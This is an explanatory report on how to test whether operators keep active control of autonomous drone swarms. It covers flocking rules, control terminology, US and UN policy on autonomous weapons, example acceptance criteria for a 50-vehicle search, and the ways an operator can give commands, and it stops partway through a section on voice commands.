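# Testing Autonomous Swarms: Operator Control and the Evaluation of Emergent Behaviour

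## What a swarm is and what active control requires

A military swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft but sometimes boats or ground robots, that coordinate largely by themselves. A person gives the group a task, and the vehicles work out their spacing, their routes and who does what as they go. Swarms appeal to armed forces because one person might direct dozens or hundreds of vehicles. *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues, 2022), a survey published by the Australian Army, describes demonstrations in military settings with 20 to 250 vehicles. Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which a single "swarm commander" gave high-level directions through a virtual reality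 interface instead of driving each vehicle.

The person who has to judge whether a group like this is under human control and fit to deploy first needs a few terms, and the people who use these terms rarely agree on what they mean.

### Swarms, light shows and fleets

"Swarm" itself has no agreed definition, as Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli pointed out in UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They settled on robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* has a broader test, three or more platforms under one command with a shared mission, and this would let in a fleet that one central computer steers. At the narrow end, the British defence engineering company Roke, in Roke's *Squads vs Swarms*, reserves the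 word for interchangeable vehicles that all follow the same programmed behaviour. (Roke is selling an alternative to swarms, so it has some reason to keep the category small.)

The most useful definition for testing comes from robotics. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes robots that coordinate through local control laws, with each robot acting on its own state and on what is nearby, including its neighbours. So a swarm is a group whose joint behaviour arises mainly from each vehicle reacting to its neighbours and surroundings, without a controller steering each vehicle. The word "mainly" is needed because some modern swarms also include some central coordination, as Hepworth and colleagues note.

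A drone light show is usually not a swarm. The designers work out every drone's path before take-off, and each drone follows its path on schedule even if the one beside it drifts. Computer animators faced the same choice between scripting each path and letting individuals react. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, argued that scripting every bird in an animated flock would be tedious and error-prone, that the birds would probably collide somewhere, and that later edits would be painful. Reynolds had each simulated bird steer itself instead. This saves labour but makes the result harder to approve, because a reviewer can check a light show's paths for conflicts the day before, while a swarm's paths form only during flight.

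A fleet whose vehicles receive their tasks one by one can also look like a swarm. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (2021) gives the example of a patrol in which each drone flies its own route within its own zone. If a drone fails, its zone goes unwatched until a person or a central program reassigns it. UNIDIR calls this centralised control, and contrasts it with "ensemble-level" control, where the operator broadcasts a command to the whole group and each vehicle decides how to carry it out. Piloted drones are even less like a swarm. Roke makes this point about the small drones in Ukraine that need a person to fly them or give them detailed instructions, however many are in the air at once.

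### How three rules make a flock

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole group that nobody wrote into any single vehicle's rules. The standard example is the flock that Reynolds built out of "boids", simulated birds with three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that are too close.
- Alignment: match the speed and heading of nearby neighbours.
- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the nearby neighbours.

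There is no leader, and no rule mentions a flock. Boids released near one another still gather, line up and turn together.

Everything depends on how strongly each rule counts. In the version that Makiguchi and Inoue (2010), in *Numerical study on the emergence of anisotropy in artificial flocks*, used, each agent computes a steering direction for cohesion (C), alignment (A) and separation (S), multiplies each by a weight, and adds its current direction of travel:

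$$v_{\text{new}} = \frac{P_0 C + P_1 A + P_2 S + P_3 v_{\text{old}}}{|P_0 C + P_1 A + P_2 S + P_3 v_{\text{old}}|}$$

The denominator only keeps the result at a fixed length, while the weights P₀ to P₃ determine how the swarm behaves. Makiguchi and Inoue put 100 agents in empty three-dimensional space and ran each set of weights 200 times from different starting positions. With cohesion on and alignment and separation set to zero, the agents crowded together and averaged about 2,092 collisions per run. With all three rules in balance, they formed a flock and never collided.

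Makiguchi and Inoue used a score for how closely a flock resembles real starlings, which tend not to have their nearest neighbour directly in front or behind. The balanced flock scored 0.744. Another set of weights scored 0.931 but produced about 571 crashes per run. The score ignores distance, so a group could do very well on it while its members ran into each other. The agents were points with no wingspan, and there was no wind, so the crash counts don't carry over to any aircraft, but a good score on the wrong measure can also mislead someone testing a real swarm.

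It takes even less to split a flock. *JAX, M.D* (2019) reports that with the cohesion weight set to zero, its simulated boids still tend to move in one direction but often drift apart. A flock can also split with cohesion on, because the rule pulls each boid only towards its nearby neighbours. Reynolds pointed out that a boid with close neighbours does not react when the rest of the flock turns away. If ten vehicles meet a tower and five pass on each side, none of the three rules draws the two halves back together once they are out of each other's sensing range. Reynolds counted this as a strength because real flocks split around obstacles, but it would probably be a problem for an operator who believes there is one swarm in the air.

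Other rules can have the same effect. *Threat Evasion and Information Propagation in Cognitive Flocks* (2026) adds a reaction to predators and finds that a flock breaks up when subgroups turn in opposite directions and fail to rejoin. This becomes more likely as speed rises or the reaction gets stronger, because a turn takes time to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Larger flocks ought to split more easily for the same reason, though the study did not vary flock size.

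Real drone swarms are also sensitive to these weights. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights of ten drones in which researchers fixed the attraction between drones and varied the alignment weight between 0.025 and 0.4. In matching simulations, with 100 runs at each setting, the group grew steadily more compact as the alignment weight increased, changing from a loose swarm to something like a school of fish. Researchers can also measure separation, cohesion and alignment directly in flight. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) reports the first two in metres and the third in metres per second for real drones, and a test can use figures like these.

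In all of these splits, every vehicle follows its rules correctly, and inspecting one afterwards would reveal no fault. Most of the difficulty in testing swarms comes from this. Reynolds encountered a mild form of the problem. He described the weights as "a precarious interrelationship that is difficult to adjust" and wrote of spending long hours on flocks that did not go where they should. The remedy was a target point that every boid steered towards and that the animator could move ahead of the flock. This is a simple form of operator control, since the person moves only one point and the boids' rules determine the rest of the flock's motion.

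### In, on and out of the loop

An operator is useful even when a swarm steers itself. Kolling and colleagues point out that a person can notice when the automation is performing badly, may have information the vehicles can't access, and can pass on changes to the mission's goals.

People usually describe a human's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. A human is in the loop if the machine must wait for their approval before acting, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. Humans are out of the loop if the machine acts with nobody in a position to intervene.

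In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites legal scholars who use "the loop" for an entire algorithmic decision process, and an IBM page that recommends human-in-the-loop methods because they help make an actual person accountable. But a person can be accountable for a machine without being able to stop it. Officials blur the terms too. In ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a US defence official named Pelini, discussing the threat from drone swarms, wanted a system fast enough to offer solutions to the operator "or operate within a set of parameters". In the first case the operator chooses what to do, while in the second the system may act without waiting for the operator.

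Swarms add a further problem, because the labels only make sense for one decision at a time. An operator could be in the loop for releasing a weapon, on the loop for the choice of search area, and out of the loop for the spacing between vehicles, all in the same minute. Being out of the loop for spacing is unavoidable. UNIDIR argues that direct control of individual units would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so human involvement has to focus on the swarm as a whole. A tester can therefore check very little against a requirement for a "human on the loop" until somebody lists the decisions it applies to.

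### Positive control, and positive active control

"Positive control" is an established military term, and a more exact one, though it has two meanings.

The first applies to air traffic. US joint doctrine, as quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2025), defines positive control as a method of airspace control in which a controlling unit identifies, tracks and communicates with aircraft by electronic means. The alternative is procedural control, which relies on orders and procedures agreed beforehand, such as who may use which block of air and when. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-52, Airspace Control* (2021), positive control requires the means to locate and identify airspace users in real time, continuous communication with them, and a planned way of falling back on procedures if the equipment degrades. A newer edition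 was out by January 2026, when Self (2026) publicised it in *AFDP 3-52 Highlights*. Small drones are difficult to manage with either method because they are hard to detect, they fly low, their radio emissions can be weak, and many cannot see and avoid other aircraft.

The second meaning is nuclear. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), positive control of nuclear weapons means that they can always be used when the order comes. The US Strategic Command instruction it analyses treats part of this as the probability that crews receive a valid order and then do everything necessary to carry it out. This is a helpful model for swarms because it lets testers measure control from one end of the chain to the other. However, it covers only half of what a swarm's operator needs, since an operator with a hundred vehicles in the air will care at least as much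 about stopping them as about making them act.

"Positive active control" appears to have no official definition. Air Force airspace doctrine names positive and procedural control as its two primary methods, but neither covers command over how a group behaves. As a working definition, an operator has positive active control if they can direct, change and stop the swarm while it acts, and can confirm that it has complied.

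Any of these four abilities can be missing while the others work. Roke assumes that operators will have limited control over a swarm in operation, in some cases little more than the ability to abort the mission. Such a swarm does not meet the definition of active control, because the operator cannot redirect it. Confirmation is probably the easiest of the four to overlook. If the operator's screen showed only the average position of the ten vehicles that split around the tower, it would show a point midway between the two halves. That point is on the planned course, so the swarm would appear to have complied even though no vehicle is there.

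The definition is also narrower than "meaningful human control", the phrase that dominates legal and ethical debate about autonomous weapons. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes widespread scepticism that anyone can develop and use armed swarms in line with the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to use only necessary and proportionate force. Positive active control doesn't resolve these doubts, because an operator with perfect command of a swarm could still order it to do something unlawful. US weapons policy also sets separate requirements for human judgement. But it is hard to see how an operator without positive active control could have meaningful control in the legal sense.

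### What the tests have to settle

Engineers distinguish between verifying a system, which means checking it against its specification, and validating it, which means checking that it suits its intended use. Suppose a swarm's job is to keep an unbroken watch along a border, and its specification requires vehicles to stay at least five metres apart. If the swarm splits in two and leaves a gap in the middle while keeping the required spacing, it passes verification but fails validation. The fault lies in the specification, which does not rule out a split.

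The other distinction, between developmental and operational testing, is about who runs the test and under what conditions. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, so they can isolate one function, find the fault, fix it and test again. In operational testing, the kind of people who will use the swarm operate it under conditions as close as possible to real use, and in the United States testers independent of the developer judge the result. Developmental tests tend to focus on verification and operational tests on validation, but they can overlap. For example, an early trial with a few ordinary soldiers can reveal that the engineers have built the wrong thing, when it is much cheaper to find out.

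In any type of test, a swarm tester has to find out whether the operator controls the swarm and whether the group behaves acceptably. A good result on one is no evidence about the other. For example, Makiguchi and Inoue's crowded agents could all have turned east on command while still colliding with each other, and a flock with no collisions could hold its old heading for a full minute after the operator told it to stop.

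The questions overlap in one place, because a command is itself a disturbance. If an order for a sharp turn reaches half the vehicles a few seconds before the rest, the group briefly has two headings and can split.

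## Turning human control into requirements that can be tested

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who knows what a weapon will do and decides to launch it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can steer it or call it back afterwards. The US government has defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations, but testers can't measure it as it stands.

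Other parts of the directive are closer to testable requirements. Developers have to show, through realistic developmental and operational tests, that the system works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The interface has to be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the system changes later, including through machine learning, testers have to check it again. The system has to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

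That last demand is harder for a swarm than for a single missile, because each vehicle reacts only to what is nearby. Suppose 15 of 50 search vehicles drop out and the rest can no longer finish in time. Each remaining vehicle still has a working battery, a few neighbours and some ground to search, so nothing it detects locally would trigger a request for help. Either a ground station must assess the whole swarm's progress or the vehicles must pass an estimate of it among themselves, and the requirement should specify which.

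The 2023 edition does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a swarm that only searches. Its requirements are still worth applying to such a swarm. Verbruggen (2019) notes in *The Question of Swarms Control* that a surveillance swarm can supply the information behind a deadly strike, and that one that strays into foreign airspace could look like an attack. The wording may also change, so anyone writing requirements should check which edition is in force. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

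### Human control in the UN talks

Verbruggen found that scholars used "meaningful human control" to mean at least four different things: whether a human is in, on or out of the loop; the stages at which a human can step in; a legal device for keeping people responsible; and a design principle. Russia and the United States opposed building the UN talks around the term.

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) uses the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for a ban on systems that inherently lack such control, and treats the choice between the two phrases as less important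 than what they describe. Testers can do the same, because they would measure much the same things under either phrase.

The useful part of the rolling text is its list of measures. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a system can undertake autonomously. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a human. People should be able to deactivate it in a timely manner, or it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself. Interfaces should be understandable, and testing should include realistic simulations of operational use. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft as it stood the following summer called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for adequately predictable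 and reliable targeting functions.

None of this is binding yet. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took this as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. Testers who need a requirement before then will have to set the numbers themselves, and the final instrument may not contain any.

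It is also unclear which systems the instrument would cover. The group's September 2026 report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network the combination can change from moment to moment, as one sensor finds a candidate target and another confirms it. Read literally, the wording could cover a sensor merely because it can contribute. An unarmed search swarm might then count as part of a weapon system if it sent its findings directly to one, and a test of the swarm alone would not have examined the combined system.

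### Can limits set before launch count as control?

Much of the disagreement about swarms is over whether an operator can control one mainly by deciding beforehand how far it may go, how long it may operate, what it may look for or engage, and how many vehicles it may include.

UNIDIR observes that every swarm operation has some limits in space or time, even when they do not directly influence what the vehicles do. The argument for counting these limits as control is that people can know where the swarm is without being able to predict each vehicle's path. Each vehicle can check its own position and clock against its limits without data from its neighbours, so the limits could hold however unexpectedly the group behaves. This appeals to governments that dislike close supervision. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye's delegation said that nobody should read the expert group's text as requiring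 constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Limits can also convey a commander's intentions quite well. Verbruggen compares two American missile defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders using the naval Aegis system write a doctrine for each new mission that restricts how it may operate, and a person has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Patriot operators choose between modes that the designers programmed in advance. Some analysts conclude that Aegis reflects the commander's intent, while Patriot reflects that of its designers and testers. Swarm "playbooks", from which an operator picks a ready-made group behaviour, have the same problem as Patriot, so it matters who set the limits and whether they set them for the current mission.

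Verbruggen argues the other side. An operator can't command the swarm itself, because only the individual vehicles physically exist. The operator switches algorithms, changes settings, steers a leader or places virtual beacons, and the group's behaviour follows from how the vehicles react. Engineers can therefore check every vehicle without having checked how the group behaves. Some researchers Verbruggen cites doubt that an operator could reliably abort the mission of a swarm that had started to behave dangerously. If nobody can predict what the swarm will do inside its boundary, choosing the boundary seems to give the operator little control, yet the operator would still take the blame for the result.

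Some of this evidence is dated. Verbruggen wrote when almost all swarms flew only in simulations or laboratories, and expected operational swarms to be decades away. Researchers have since flown small swarms outdoors and measured their behaviour. Verbruggen also thought that verifying a swarm was difficult but not fundamentally impossible. However, better engineering won't remove the objection about what happens inside the boundary if the swarm is over a town.

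Limits on area and time are the easiest to enforce, because each vehicle can do so alone. A limit on how many vehicles can do something at the same time is harder. Suppose no more than five vehicles may fly below 30 metres at once, and the swarm splits into two halves that lose radio contact with each other. Each half sends five vehicles down, so ten are below 30 metres. The designers can prevent this by choosing the five vehicles before launch, but then the swarm can't always send the closest vehicle.

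Limits on targets can go out of date during the mission. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has returned to purely civilian use by the time of the strike. A target description that was accurate at launch would then match a protected object. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. For the same reason, target limits alone won't settle the doubts about lawful use that Hälterlein describes.

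UNIDIR notes that the limits can also change how the swarm behaves. If a vehicle near the boundary has a neighbour too close on its inner side, the separation rule pushes it out while the boundary rule turns it back. Many vehicles in this position could crowd along the edge or push one another over it. The boundary therefore needs to be tested with all fifty vehicles, even if it works for one.

Preset limits are useful, but they don't amount to positive active control. A swarm that flew inside its boundary for 40 minutes with its radio off would respect every limit, but the operator could not redirect it, stop it or find out what it was doing. That might be acceptable over empty hills, but the requirements for most other missions should cover both the limits and the operator's ability to intervene.

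### How a bad swarm passes a vague requirement

For example, a swarm of 50 small unarmed aircraft might search 12 square kilometres of hills for the crew of a crashed plane. Its specification might require that "the operator remains in control of the swarm at all times".

In a hypothetical trial, the operator gives a swarm 20 orders to move its search to a new sector, and the swarm acknowledges all of them. The screen shows the swarm as a single marker, placed on the largest group of vehicles, and after every order the marker arrives in the right sector. The operator rates the feeling of control at six out of seven. The testers conclude that the operator remained in control, which would be hard to dispute based on the wording of the requirement.

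Now suppose an independent tracking system recorded every vehicle. After 17 of the orders, all 50 vehicles moved. After the other three, 30 vehicles moved and 20 kept searching the old sector without the operator noticing. The swarm might meet even a requirement for "high average compliance", because on average 47 of the 50 vehicles (94%) obeyed each order.

The vague wording can also cause a good system to be rejected. Another tester might see vehicles moving around with no clear pattern for 40 seconds after an order, decide that the operator had lost control, and reject a swarm that was only rearranging itself. Two testers could reach opposite verdicts from the same recordings without either making a mistake.

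### Acceptance criteria for a 50-vehicle search

An acceptance criterion is a measurable result that a system must reach to pass a test. The criteria below are examples for the search swarm, and no authority has set the numbers in them.

| What the requirement covers | What testers measure | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may command what | Whether commands from each role take effect | In 100 attempts, no command takes effect from a role without authority to give it |
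| Time from command to compliance | Time from the operator confirming an order until at least 48 vehicles obey it and keep obeying for 30 seconds | 90 seconds or less for at least 95% of orders |
| Share of vehicles complying | Each vehicle's response, from independent tracking | Never fewer than 45 of 50 on any order, and the screen identifies every vehicle that has not complied |
| Boundary breaches | Distance and time outside the search area | No vehicle ever more than 50 metres outside; at most two smaller breaches per hour across the swarm, each under 10 seconds |
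| Operator's account of the swarm | Answers to questions at random moments, compared with tracking | At least 90% correct while the swarm is whole, and at least 90% while it is split |
| A task the swarm cannot finish | Response after testers ground vehicles or cut the time available | Within 60 seconds the swarm alerts the operator or ends the search, every time, without extending its area or time |

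The first row depends on a list of decisions. Verbruggen describes function allocation, in which designers assign each step of a task to a human or a machine. For the search, the mission commander might set the outer boundary and the finishing time, the operator might choose sectors within it, and a safety officer might have authority only to stop the flight. The vehicles would handle spacing and routes. This division also gives the rolling text's ban on "significant" changes a definite meaning, since the swarm may alter its spacing but not its area.

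The time limit should come from the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the vehicles fly at 10 metres per second and the nearest aircraft approach path is 1,200 metres beyond the search area. A group that leaves the area in that direction gets there in 120 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to notice and give an order, the swarm has at most 90 seconds to comply. The clock starts when the operator confirms the order, not when the vehicles receive it, because otherwise a slow radio link would not count against the system. (The reliability of the stop command needs its own tests.)

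A target of 95% also means little without a number of trials. If the swarm meets the time limit on 20 orders out of 20, its true success rate could still be well below 95%. To show a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 orders with no misses (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05) or 93 orders with one miss. This assumes that the orders are independent, which is doubtful if they all come from one flight.

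It would be tempting to skip these trials and calculate the group's compliance from the reliability of one vehicle. If each vehicle independently obeyed 98% of orders, the chance that at least 48 of 50 obeyed a given order would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{50-k}\approx 0.92$$

which is below the 95% target. At 99% per vehicle the result rises to about 0.99, so a designer might think that better vehicles would settle the matter. But vehicles in a swarm react to their neighbours, and when one ignores an order the vehicles around it may follow it. In the imaginary trial, 20 vehicles stayed behind together. If vehicles failed independently 1% of the time, 20 failures on the same order would practically never happen. The formula is useful for rejecting a swarm whose vehicles are too unreliable, but it can't be used to accept one.

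The boundary criterion allows small breaches because wind and positioning errors will push some vehicles over the line. If it allowed none, testers would probably start excusing small breaches informally. The measurements have to come from outside the swarm, because a vehicle with a faulty position reading can report that it is inside the area when it is not.

To get the operator's account of the swarm, testers could pause the display without warning and ask how many groups there are, where they are and whether the swarm has carried out the last order. Verbruggen reports that operators often judge a swarm by its visible shape, which does not always reflect how well it is performing. The criterion scores split swarms separately because, if the swarm is whole 90% of the time, an operator who always answers "one group" will be right 90% of the time but miss every split.

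All six criteria need stated conditions, such as wind speed, the share of radio messages lost and the number of vehicles already out of action. Without these conditions, a developer could meet every number on a calm day with a perfect radio link. The test also needs a criterion for the mission itself, such as searching 90% of the area within 40 minutes. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid boundary breaches would be to keep the vehicles bunched in the middle of the area, where they would find almost nobody.

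## Choosing how the operator gives commands

Suppose halfway through the 50-vehicle search, the operator learns that the crew of the crashed plane is probably in the eastern valley. The operator could select 20 vehicles and send them there, change a setting so that the whole group spreads out, fly one vehicle east and let the others follow, place a virtual marker in the valley, shade the valley on a map, or say "concentrate on the eastern valley".

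These orders have the same purpose but specify different things. An operator who selects 20 vehicles has said which ones must move, so testers can count how many arrive. An operator who shades a map has not told any particular vehicle to move, so a criterion such as "at least 48 of 50 vehicles obey" has no clear meaning. Designers must therefore choose the command methods before testers can finish writing the criteria.

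### Selecting a behaviour or a prepared play

With selection, the operator drags a box around some vehicles and picks a behaviour for them from a list, much as in a strategy computer game. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) gave operators seven behaviours: stop, come to a point, leave a point, travel in a common direction, gather, spread out ("deploy") and wander at random. Each selected robot switches to the control law for that behaviour and works out its own movements. Under "deploy", for example, a robot finds the part of the map that is closer to it than to any other robot, moves towards the centre of that part, and repeats this as its neighbours move.

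The operator decides which robots act and what kind of action they take, but not where each one ends up. Selection can also fail even when every selected robot follows the command. In the experiment, robots that lost contact with the base station disappeared from the operator's screen and kept wandering, so an operator who drew a box around the whole visible swarm would miss them.

A prepared play bundles several behaviours and their settings under one name, such as "search a valley", so that the operator makes one choice instead of many. Someone still has to compose the play, which is harder than it sounds. In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues asked 21 people to get 10 simulated robots past obstacles to a goal by listing behaviours and durations in advance, for example flocking east for 12 seconds and then gathering for five.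 Participants had four minutes for each of 12 maps. Eleven of them could also enter only the durations and have an algorithm search for the behaviours that would get the robots to the goal with the least travel.

The aid made little difference. The people who had it used it for only 25.3% of their sequences, and the two groups did not differ significantly in path length or in the time they took. The algorithm took up to eight seconds to return a route. If the durations were too short to reach the goal, it returned the route that ended closest to it, even if this left the robots behind an obstacle. Frequent users produced shorter paths, but they chose how often to use the aid, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

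Li and colleagues suspect that people would rather switch behaviours as they watch the swarm than plan a whole sequence. If so, it seems better for specialists to write and test plays before a mission than for an operator to compose them during one. But these plays, like Patriot's modes, may not reflect the commander's intentions.

### Changing the swarm's parameters

The operator can change a parameter of the current control law instead of switching to a different one. The 2015 survey by Kolling and colleagues describes a model with three zones around each agent, in which separation applies in the nearest zone, alignment in the middle one and cohesion in the farthest. Changing the sizes of the zones can produce four group behaviours: a loose swarm, a ring, and two kinds of flock whose members travel in parallel.

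In the 2013 paper, Kolling and colleagues call this kind of control arguably the most indirect form of influence on a swarm, while Li and colleagues say it can be rapid and direct. They seem to have different parameters in mind. Li's example is the heading of a flock, and "fly east" means the same thing for one vehicle as for fifty. Kolling's example is the distance at which robots attract or repel each other. The operator sets this rule for individual robots and has to guess how the group will behave.

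Changing the second kind of parameter can cause an abrupt failure. An operator who keeps increasing the spacing between search vehicles might cover more ground each time, until the vehicles can no longer sense their neighbours and the group disperses. Every vehicle would correctly acknowledge the new spacing, so the acknowledgements would not reveal the problem. Restoring the earlier spacing may not help, because the group's behaviour in the three-zone model also depends on where the agents start. Testers should therefore try both increasing and decreasing the setting, including changes from one extreme to the other.

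### Steering the swarm continuously

The operator can fly one vehicle as a leader, which the others follow through their ordinary flocking rules. These rules determine how closely the others keep to the operator's chosen path. The operator can instead fly a "predator" that the others avoid. According to Kolling and colleagues, earlier experiments found that leaders were more effective at influencing a coherent flock, while predators could divide one into subgroups.

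The leader can carry out an order perfectly while part of the swarm never receives it. Li and colleagues cite research in which the way a command spreads, such as by broadcast or from neighbour to neighbour, changed the time a swarm took to settle on it by a factor of up to 1,000, the difference between one second and about 17 minutes. The swarm can also lose its leader, so testers should remove the leader mid-turn, measure how long the group takes to find another, and check whether it keeps turning in the meantime.

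An operator can also steer the whole group without a leader. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, Chen, Giannoli and Floreano (2026) had 14 people guide 15 simulated drones through obstacle courses. Each participant wore a headset that showed the view from a drone near the back. Leaning moved the swarm forwards, backwards or sideways. Raising both hands made it climb, moving them apart increased the spacing between drones, and turning the head turned the view. Each drone combined these commands with its own rules for spacing, alignment and avoiding obstacles. The participants also flew the courses with a conventional transmitter, which has two sticks and a knob.

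Body control was 19.4% faster, saving about 22 seconds per course, and 13 of the 14 participants improved. It let them do several things at once, such as climbing while tightening the formation. But everyone found it more physically demanding, and several people noticed that leaning forwards also lowered their hands, so the swarm descended when they only wanted it to advance. That could be a serious fault over hills. Chen and colleagues suggest supporting the arms or measuring hand height relative to the torso.

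The experiment can't show that body movement itself caused the improvement, because the researchers calibrated the body controls to each person and smoothed their signals but did neither for the transmitter. They also detected no difference in crashes or in drones losing touch with the group, though 14 people are too few to rule one out. A fair comparison for procurement would use the same calibration and smoothing for both devices.

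### Placing virtual beacons

A beacon is a software marker on the operator's map with a location, a radius and a behaviour. While a robot is inside the radius of one or more beacons, it adopts the behaviour of the nearest. The operator doesn't need to know where the robots are, because a signal broadcast to the area will reach any that are there. This is useful for standing instructions. A beacon beside a radio mast could send every passing robot around the mast, while an operator using selection would have to redirect each group as it arrived.

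In return, the operator gives up the choice of which vehicles respond and how many. A beacon meant for five vehicles might capture thirty, and a forgotten one will keep redirecting vehicles for the rest of the mission.

Kolling and colleagues compared beacons with selection in their 2013 experiment. Each of the 32 participants used one of the two methods to run five-minute missions with 50 to 200 simulated robots. The robots had to find objects that appeared at random, collect information from them and send it back to a base. In missions with 100 robots, participants using selection scored 779 on average, and those using beacons scored 627.

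The reason seems to be that beacons affected too many robots. A command changed the behaviour of about 10 robots with selection and about 30 with beacons. People with beacons gave fewer commands (39 per mission, against 56) but caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour, and those whose commands affected more robots tended to score lower. Scores also fell as swarms grew, by about 0.8 points per extra robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons. This was probably not because large swarms were less capable. The researchers gave each robot weaker sensors in larger swarms, but the scores of a fully autonomous swarm hardly changed with size.

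However, on the open map, participants using either method did worse on average than having no operator at all. Robots left to wander at random after launch collected 64% of the available information, compared with 49% when people used selection and 38% when they used beacons. On the three maps with the most complicated obstacles, neither method differed significantly from having no operator.

This result is limited evidence because the task was simple and fully known in advance, which favours automation, and the participants had only 25 minutes of practice. An experienced operator using selection collected 72% on the open map. But the result is still a strong reason to include an idle operator in every comparison of command methods. Without one, a tester would see only 779 against 627 and might approve an interface that made the swarm perform worse.

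### Drawing where the vehicles should be

On a touchscreen, the operator can shade the places where the swarm should spend its time and leave the vehicles to divide themselves up. Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, in *A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control*, built this into a game between two simulated swarms. A player draws areas that attract vehicles in blue and areas that repel them in green, and the software smooths the drawing into a density map. The vehicles then try to reduce a measure of the difference between the map and where they have actually been:

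$$E = q\sum_k \Lambda_k\,(c_k - \phi_k)^2$$

To calculate this, the software breaks the drawing and the vehicles' paths into simple wave patterns, from coarse to fine. Here φₖ is the strength of pattern k in the drawing, cₖ is its strength in the paths, Λₖ is the weight given to that pattern, and q scales the total. E is zero when the swarm has divided its time exactly as the drawing specifies. Ten times a second, each vehicle uses information from the others to choose a movement that should reduce E.

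The formula doesn't depend on which vehicle is where or how many there are. Meyer and colleagues gave the same drawings to groups of 6, 12 and 24, and all three converged on the shaded areas. If vehicles drop out during a mission, the operator therefore doesn't have to give the order again. Drawing also let a player specify two areas at once, while the flocking method they compared it with needed one order after another.

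E is an average over time, so it can miss gaps in coverage. Suppose the operator's shading puts 60% of the search effort in the eastern valley for the next 10 minutes. With 50 vehicles, that is 300 of the 500 vehicle-minutes. Thirty vehicles could stay there for all 10 minutes, or all 50 could go for six minutes and then leave. Both match the shading, but the second leaves the valley empty for four minutes. If the vehicles must watch the valley continuously, the requirement also needs a limit on the longest gap.

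The game was a demonstration and not a study of users, so it can't show that people control swarms better by drawing. Each vehicle flew at its own fixed altitude to prevent collisions, which means that it also didn't test what happens when an operator shades an area too small for the swarm. And drawing has a cost that the researchers point out themselves: while a player works on a detailed shape, they aren't looking at the swarm. (What the operator should be looking at is a question about displays.)

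### Stating a goal in speech or text

Language can express orders that are awkward to give in any other way, such as "search the valley, but come back if the wind picks up". It is also the easiest form of command to misunderstand, so a well-designed system processes the operator's words in several steps before the vehicles act on them.

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) gives "stop what you are doing" as an example of an ambiguous order. The order could mean "suspend", where a drone hovers and waits, or "abort", where it ends the mission and returns or lands. If the search operator says, "Red team, stop what you are doing and check the valley", and the search area has two valleys, it is also unclear which valley the team should check.

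1. **Interpretation.** A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a language model fills in a fixed form: the action, the vehicles it applies to, any details, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the recogniser wrote "read team", the model corrects it to "red team" and lowers the confidence by at least 0.1. The word "stop" could still become either "suspend" or "abort".
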